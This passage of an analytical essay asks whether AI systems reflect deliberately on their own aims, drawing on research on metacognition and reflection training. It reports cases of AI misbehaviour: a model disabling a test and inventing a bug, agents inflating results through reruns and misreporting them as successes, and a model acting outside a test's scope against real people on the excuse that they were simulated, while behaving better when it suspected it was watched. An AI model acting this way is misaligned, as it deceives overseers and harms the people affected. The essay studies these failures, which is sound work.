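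In 88% of cases, Claude still argued for the option it had rejected, and in 11% it ended its reply. When the researchers planted a factual error or an obviously wrong preference, such as a campaigner against high living costs wanting food to be more expensive, Claude argued for the planted choice only 3% of the time. It may have let the planted preference stand in the earlier cases because no fact contradicted it. In Rousse's terms, this looks like noticing a tension without revising anything. Maya does something similar when she feels uneasy about an excuse but sends it anyway.

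### Training on reflections nobody asks for

The same study tested whether practice at reflecting changes what a model does when it isn't reflecting. Its method, counterfactual reflection training, teaches a model what it would say if someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand tasks, stopped it at a random point in each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

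To produce the answers, the researchers gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a few paragraphs applying the relevant ones to the task. In one example, the model had disabled a function to silence a failing test, and its reflection described this as deceptive. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model on the reflections but not on how to do the tasks.

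The researchers ran two tests that did not ask the model to reflect. In the first, the model had to write a progress report in 27 long transcripts where an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one by editing the code. In the second, 100 role-plays gave the model a professional job with a hidden deceptive purpose, such as exaggerating legal risks to win larger fees. Another model graded the replies from 0 (openly admitting the deception) to 1 (fully carrying it out). The researchers also repeated the tests while suppressing the patterns for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training.

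| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, patterns suppressed | Trained, patterns suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden purpose | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Training made the model much more honest on both tests. On the invented bugs, suppressing the new patterns removed nearly all of the improvement and did not affect the original model, which is strong evidence that the patterns caused the improvement. The evidence from the role-plays is weaker. Suppression made both models more deceptive there, and the trained model's lead in honesty fell only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of that lead must have come from something else.

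Anthropic concludes that teaching the model what to say "has shaped what it thinks". For the invented bugs, this seems right in a practical sense, since concepts the model had learned to state when asked also guided its behavior when nobody asked. The result also suggests that reflection can matter even when it doesn't happen at the time of acting, which fits Rousse's view that people need the capacity to reflect but seldom have to use it. However, the researchers compared the trained model only with the original, so the results don't show whether reading the same principles as ordinary text would have worked as well.

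Anthropic chose the principles, and the model applied them in its reflections without having to make up its mind about them during training. The principles could still be the model's own, because children also learn honesty from adults who keep asking, "Was that fair?" But a child makes a principle her own partly by becoming able to question it, for example by deciding that a surprise party justifies a small lie. The two tests measured whether the model acted on its principles, but did not present it with a good reason to revise one.

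### What survives, and how to measure it

The distinction between predicting and deciding holds up against the objections. Maya's case shows that neither perfect self-monitoring nor good control of one's thinking amounts to a decision. However, the objections do undermine the claim that deliberate self-reflection is a higher level of thought, because people carry it out with monitoring and ordinary deliberation. It is better understood as a particular use of those abilities, in which the result binds what one does next. A system might therefore have these abilities and never use them in this way.

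Several parts of deliberate self-reflection are measurable. To test persistence, researchers could give a system a lasting record of its positions and see whether those positions still guide it in a new conversation. To test whether it can account for its choices, they could compare the reasons it gives with the factors that drive those choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) investigates this by having models choose between options with graded attributes and say which attribute mattered most.

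Revising an aim is harder to test, but Kumaran's approach suggests a design. Suppose an agent aims to answer every customer within an hour because customers seemed to want speed. In one version of the test, it receives data showing that customers would rather wait a day for a correct answer. In the other, it receives an equally forceful message with no data. An agent that drops the aim both times is following the context, and one that keeps it both times is ignoring the data. If the agent drops the aim only when given the data, and the change lasts into later work, it has done much of what Rousse asks for. To count as deliberate self-reflection, it would also have to raise the question without being told to, for instance after noticing a run of complaints.

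Such a test would not show whether the agent cares about being right, which Rousse also requires. We have no direct measure of this in people either. To judge whether Maya has made up her mind, we look at what she does before Saturday, such as turning down the party, and whether she can say why.

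## Whether current AI lacks deliberate self-reflection

Many researchers say that current AI lacks metacognition or self-reflection, but they disagree about what is missing. Some think AI systems lack a component, such as a controller that supervises the rest of the system. Others think they lack skills, such as recognising when to ask for advice. Others look for self-governance partly outside the model, in the people and institutions that use it. Most of these claims are about monitoring and control, and only a few are about a system's ability to reconsider its own aims.

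### A missing part

Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, list seven abilities that they say current AI lacks: monitoring its own errors, knowing the limits of its knowledge, changing how it learns, changing its goals, repairing its internal representations, learning from physical experience, and acting on its own initiative. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Brains check their own confidence, keep learning, and rearrange their goals as circumstances change.
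2. AI models stop learning when training ends, process every input along fixed pathways, and get their goals from prompts and rewards.
3. Making a model larger changes none of this.
4. AI therefore needs a new architecture that joins perception, memory, learning and action in a continuous loop.

If current AI systems lack deliberate self-reflection, we would expect them to make confident errors that they cannot detect, stick rigidly to the goals they are given, and do nothing without instructions.

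Cacioli found informative signals of uncertainty in small models that were already available in 2025, such as Llama-3-8B. So Amiri Golilarz and colleagues' claim that neural networks don't signal uncertainty internally and can't tell their reliable outputs from their unreliable ones was too strong even then. The argument about size is also weaker than it seems, because R1-Zero learned to check its work and backtrack when its developers changed what they rewarded, without any change of architecture.

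Their point about learning has held up better. Developers usually leave a model's weights unchanged while people use it, so a decision the model reaches in one conversation lasts only if it is stored somewhere, such as in a file of notes.

Changing goals is the item on the list closest to deliberate self-reflection. AI agents often drop one way of fixing a bug and try another, but their goal stays the same. *Bridging the Gap* claims that they can't judge a goal to be mistaken and drop it for that reason. Success at a task someone else has set can't refute this claim.

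Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a more practical case for a supervising part. They start from the cost of computation. Reasoning models are expensive to run, and developers have only crude ways of deciding when a model has thought enough. People, by contrast, decide how long to study and when to ask for help. The paper therefore recommends adding a controller that chooses how to handle each problem, and training the whole system to minimise

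average of (error + α × cost of the chosen method) + β × overhead of the controller

where α and β express how much computation matters compared with accuracy. Without a controller, the last term is zero, but the system has to treat every problem the same way. Chuprov and colleagues predict that a controller will often save more than it costs, as it could in the 100-question example.

They answer three objections. The first is that computation will become so abundant that systems won't need to ration it. They reply that monitoring uncertainty makes a system more robust at any scale. The second is that a system can simply generate several answers and check them afterwards. They reply that this uses even more computation and may take too long for a system that has to act immediately. The third is that AI already does all this under other names. They largely agree, but complain that researchers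 solve isolated problems with ad hoc methods and have no common theory. That criticism is fair, but in making it they concede that many current systems have some form of metacognition.

Their case study also shows how little a system can do and still be called metacognitive. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without revealing their data. Each sends changes to a central server, which combines them. In a simulation with retinal scans, 4 of 20 participants sent changes learned from deliberately mislabelled images. The researchers compared six ways for the server to combine the changes, some of which failed to exclude all the bad participants. The best results came from a method that excluded participants whose changes were too far from the rest, with the limit set at 2.5 standard deviations.

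This counts as monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's sense, but it is also ordinary outlier detection with a limit that people chose. The server cannot assess whether the outliers might be right, let alone whether the shared model is worth training.

### Missing skills

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that AI has become smart without becoming wise. They use "wisdom" to mean skill with problems that analysis can't solve, for instance because the values at stake have no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation is unlike anything the thinker has met.

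In an example from Johnson and colleagues, Daphne, a leading heart specialist, consults a much more junior colleague. Two of her sensible rules, "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts", conflict. To choose between them, she has to recognise that she doesn't understand the patient's symptoms, seek out someone who may know more, consider whether this patient's case makes that person's knowledge less relevant, and accept the colleague's view. Johnson and colleagues call rules like hers object-level strategies, and the skills she uses to choose between them metacognitive strategies. People use metacognitive strategies to get the right information, settle conflicts between rules, and check that the result makes sense.

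Johnson and colleagues think AI systems are much worse at metacognition than at applying rules. One reason is that developers usually train models on whether the output is good, so a model can score well for the wrong reasons. Another is that language models produce each token without explicitly planning ahead. The researchers therefore suspect that better metacognition may need changes to prompts and architecture as well as training. They predict that AI without metacognitive skills will be unreliable, hard to understand, poor at cooperating and unsafe, especially in unfamiliar situations.

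A related argument concerns much smaller habits, such as thinking "I'd better check that" at the right moment. Skilled people have practised these habits until they no longer notice them, so they seldom write them down. The text that models learn from therefore contains many finished arguments but few of the second thoughts that improved them. On this view, models should have the necessary abilities but often fail to use them unless prompted.

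*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta et al., 2025) compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent much more of their time thinking about how to proceed. The models could do this too but often didn't, and they repeatedly checked claims they had already verified. When problems were less clearly structured, the models used a narrower range of methods, although a wider range would have helped. Prompting them to use the right kind of thinking helped on some problems but made performance worse almost as often. This fits the idea that models can think about how to proceed but lack the habit of doing so. However, the models were mostly open ones from 2025, and people thinking aloud for an experimenter may describe their strategy more than they otherwise would.

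Wisdom is also hard to test, because the outcome of a decision doesn't reliably show whether it was wise. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving models detailed dilemmas and having people or other models score their reasoning. Such scores could easily be misleading. In the experiments with the Brown prompt, volunteers strongly preferred responses in which the model described checking its work, though those responses were hardly more accurate.

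### Self-governance outside the model

Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, think it is a mistake to look for metacognition only inside a model. They consider it at three levels. The computational level covers what a system should monitor and control. The algorithmic level covers the procedures for monitoring and control, such as sampling several answers or calling a separate checker. The ecological level covers the setting, including what users see, who acts on a warning, and who is responsible afterwards.

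They give the example of an automated system that refuses someone a loan. Software can work out what change would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income, but telling the applicant to make that change may be bad advice. The applicant may have no way to earn more, a higher income may not make the bank see them as less risky, or the bank may change its system before they reapply. A system that governs itself well would decide whether to give the advice, qualify it, revise it, pass it to a person or withhold it. It would also change its standards if earlier advice had failed.

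Ji and colleagues describe the right stopping point as

m* = the fewest further revisions after which the answer is good enough for the goal and within the limits

The limits come partly from the setting. A rough figure may be enough for an applicant who wants to understand the decision, but someone about to take a second job because of the advice needs a much more accurate one. This account therefore predicts that the same warning signal will help in some settings but not others. For example, if the software is 60% confident in its advice but the bank's website doesn't display that figure, the applicant gains nothing from it.

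This prediction is plausible, and other researchers have found that how a system presents its confidence affects how much people rely on it. The prediction also explains why testing a model alone can be misleading. SOFAI-LM fixed far more faulty programs than a reasoning model alone, largely because an outside check identified which attempts had failed.

If a bank employee catches a model's bad advice before it reaches the applicant, the bank has governed itself, but the model may have contributed only the mistake. Ji and colleagues accept that self-governance may be spread over models, tools, users and organisations. That view is useful for deciding whether the bank's service is safe. To find out whether the model itself reflects, we would have to remove the employee and see what changes.

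### Long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on harder, mostly software tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

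The exact number is uncertain because it depends on estimates of how long the tasks take people. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would turn 27 hours into about 12 or 62.

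Even 12 hours is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems can't detect their own errors. Suppose a 27-hour task consists of 324 five-minute steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. A model that succeeds half the time can leave only about one mistake uncorrected per 470 steps, so it must either make very few mistakes or repair most of those it makes. As far as is publicly known, these models do this without a separate reflective module, which counts against the claim that long, self-directed work requires one.

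These results provide less evidence about deliberate self-reflection. An agent writing software can run its program and see it fail, so it doesn't have to find every error by examining its own thinking. The agent is also given a goal, and its score doesn't depend on whether it asks if the goal is a good one.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Johnson and colleagues predicted this pattern, in which AI performs worse the harder its answers are to check.

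A model could also design poor tests because it has had little relevant practice. Developers improve models at mathematics and coding by rewarding right answers, which is difficult to do for tasks where nobody can quickly say what a right answer is. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show a model its rejected designs and ask what is wrong with them. If it identified the faults without help, it probably had the knowledge but failed to use it. If it couldn't, it would need to learn more about designing tests, and reflecting for longer wouldn't help.

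### Errors that models notice

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an open-ended research task that the research institute Epoch AI gave to two models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better method of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After adjusting for the slowness of Sol's method, they found that it achieved 15% of the improvement in that paper. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

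Both models nevertheless wrote up their work as a success. They had rerun nearly identical experiments and reported the best results. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average even if the method does nothing. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports also exaggerated how new the methods were.

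Amiri Golilarz and colleagues would predict this kind of overconfidence, but as a result of errors that the models couldn't detect. The records of the models' reasoning show that both recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". (A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training.) Monitoring had identified the problem, but the models went ahead with the reruns anyway.

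The agents may have reflected on what they had noticed and still behaved badly. A scientist who fakes a result may have thought about it for weeks but cared more about a good result than an honest one, and a model rewarded for high scores might learn something similar. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherence. An agent might also identify a problem early in a long project but, through a failure of memory, not use that information when it writes the report days later.

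A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when AISI was testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access and its usual safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

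Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation to find out why. The model often acted against people even in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that this would harm real people. It also often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people were simulated. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

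Like Maya with her excuse, the model seems to have had the relevant judgement available and not been guided by it. There are several possible reasons:

- It never raised the question during the task. A direct question drew out a judgement that the work itself didn't.
- It raised the question, but training had made finishing the task a stronger influence than the answer.
- It sincerely believed that the people were simulated.
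- Its answer to the direct question was only what it had learned to say about such cases, and had little connection with how it chose its actions.

Only the first of these is plainly a lack of self-reflection. The third is a false belief, though a better reasoner might have examined it. AISI has some evidence that this belief isn't the whole explanation, because telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test didn't make it act less often. But the model may have thought that statement was part of the simulation too.

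Researchers could learn more by interrupting the model just before it acts, asking whether the action is harmful, and then letting it continue.

| Its answer | What it does next | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, this would harm someone" | Stops | It hadn't raised the question itself |
| "Yes, this would harm someone" | Goes ahead | Its judgement doesn't control its actions |
| "No, these people are simulated" | Goes ahead | It has a false belief or is making an excuse |

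Tests that interrupt a model with a question about harm would need to include runs with an unrelated interruption, since any pause might change what the model does. The question might also make the model suspect a test. Such suspicion also complicates comparisons between models. AISI found that newer Claude models acted this way less often but more often said that they were being tested. They may have better judgement, or they may behave better when they think someone is watching.

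Both investigations suggest that a dedicated error detector would have added little, because the models could already identify what was wrong. There is a stronger case that they lacked the habit of treating an error they found as a reason to stop. Anthropic's training on reflections nobody asks for shows that developers can instil a roughly similar habit, at least in tests of honesty.

### What better self-reflection would bring

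The most obvious benefit would be fewer uncorrected errors. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, a model that catches half of those it now misses could handle tasks twice as long with the same chance of success. That would raise a 27-hour horizon to 54 hours. This would be a large gain, but all methods combined have recently produced the same doubling every 3.6 months.

Better requests for help might matter more. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 5 of which are mistakes that each waste ten hours. Asking its user about an action takes 15 minutes and always prevents any mistake in it.

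| When the agent asks | Questions | Mistakes | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Always | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| On its 10 most doubtful actions, which include 4 of the mistakes | 10 | 1 | 12.5 |

Being selective helps, as it does when calling a slow solver. In Johnson and colleagues' example, Daphne also has to recognise who can help and be willing to accept an answer from someone junior, which these figures leave out.

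A system that reflects could also behave more consistently. Before taking a step that would raise its score but mislead its user, it could notice that the step conflicts with most of its instructions and with what it does elsewhere. This consistency improves behavior only if the system's aims are mostly good. In a system with bad aims, reflection would eliminate the occasional good action because it conflicts with the rest of the system's behavior.

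Johnson and colleagues doubt that developers should try to align AI with a fixed set of values. People disagree about values, and later generations may reject even the values people share today, so building current values into machines could hold back moral progress. The researchers would rather give AI good ways of reasoning and let its values develop alongside ours. For example, when several moral views conflict, a system might avoid any action that one of them counts as harmful, while trying to learn more about those views.

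This is a case for deliberate self-reflection in the full sense, but it is in tension with the hope that AI will behave consistently. A system that can rightly abandon a bad goal might also abandon a good one for reasons that only seem sound. Amiri Golilarz and colleagues want AI to form and abandon its own goals, but they don't say what criteria it should use or what would keep those goals safe.

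### What it would cost

Reflection takes computation, and checking every step could easily take more than preventing the errors is worth. Ji and colleagues point out that deliberation doesn't always improve judgement, and that good metacognition can save effort by stopping deliberation early. Chuprov and colleagues want warning signals that take almost the same short time to produce whatever the size of the problem, so that a system can produce them constantly.

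Even an accurate warning can do harm if the system has no better answer to substitute. Chuprov and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that good error detection can lower overall performance. For example, if a checker flags ten answers, eight of them wrong, and the system replaces all ten with second choices that are right only 10% of the time, it ends up with one right answer on average instead of two.

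Reflection can also produce excuses. Mythos 5's claims that its targets were simulated came from its reasoning, and a model that reasons for longer has more opportunities to find such a claim. If each attempt to justify an action has a 20% chance of sounding acceptable, and the model stops at the first success, it will find an excuse within five attempts 67% of the time. More reflection therefore helps only if the model applies the same standard to arguments for going ahead as to arguments for stopping. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could also make it harder for people to monitor a model and interpret what it does.

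There is a more general worry that a system skilled at monitoring itself could become better at hiding what its overseers need to see.

Johnson and colleagues also ask whether people would lose some of their own wisdom if they relied on machines to tell them when to doubt. They are still optimistic about wise AI, partly because people with good metacognition tend to care more about the common good. That is weak evidence about machines, because in people both traits could come from upbringing or temperament, and a language model trained to be better at one need not acquire the other. Their comparison with the alternatives is more persuasive. They accept that trying to build wise AI would add risks compared with halting all AI progress, but think it clearly better than continuing to make AI more capable without making it wiser.
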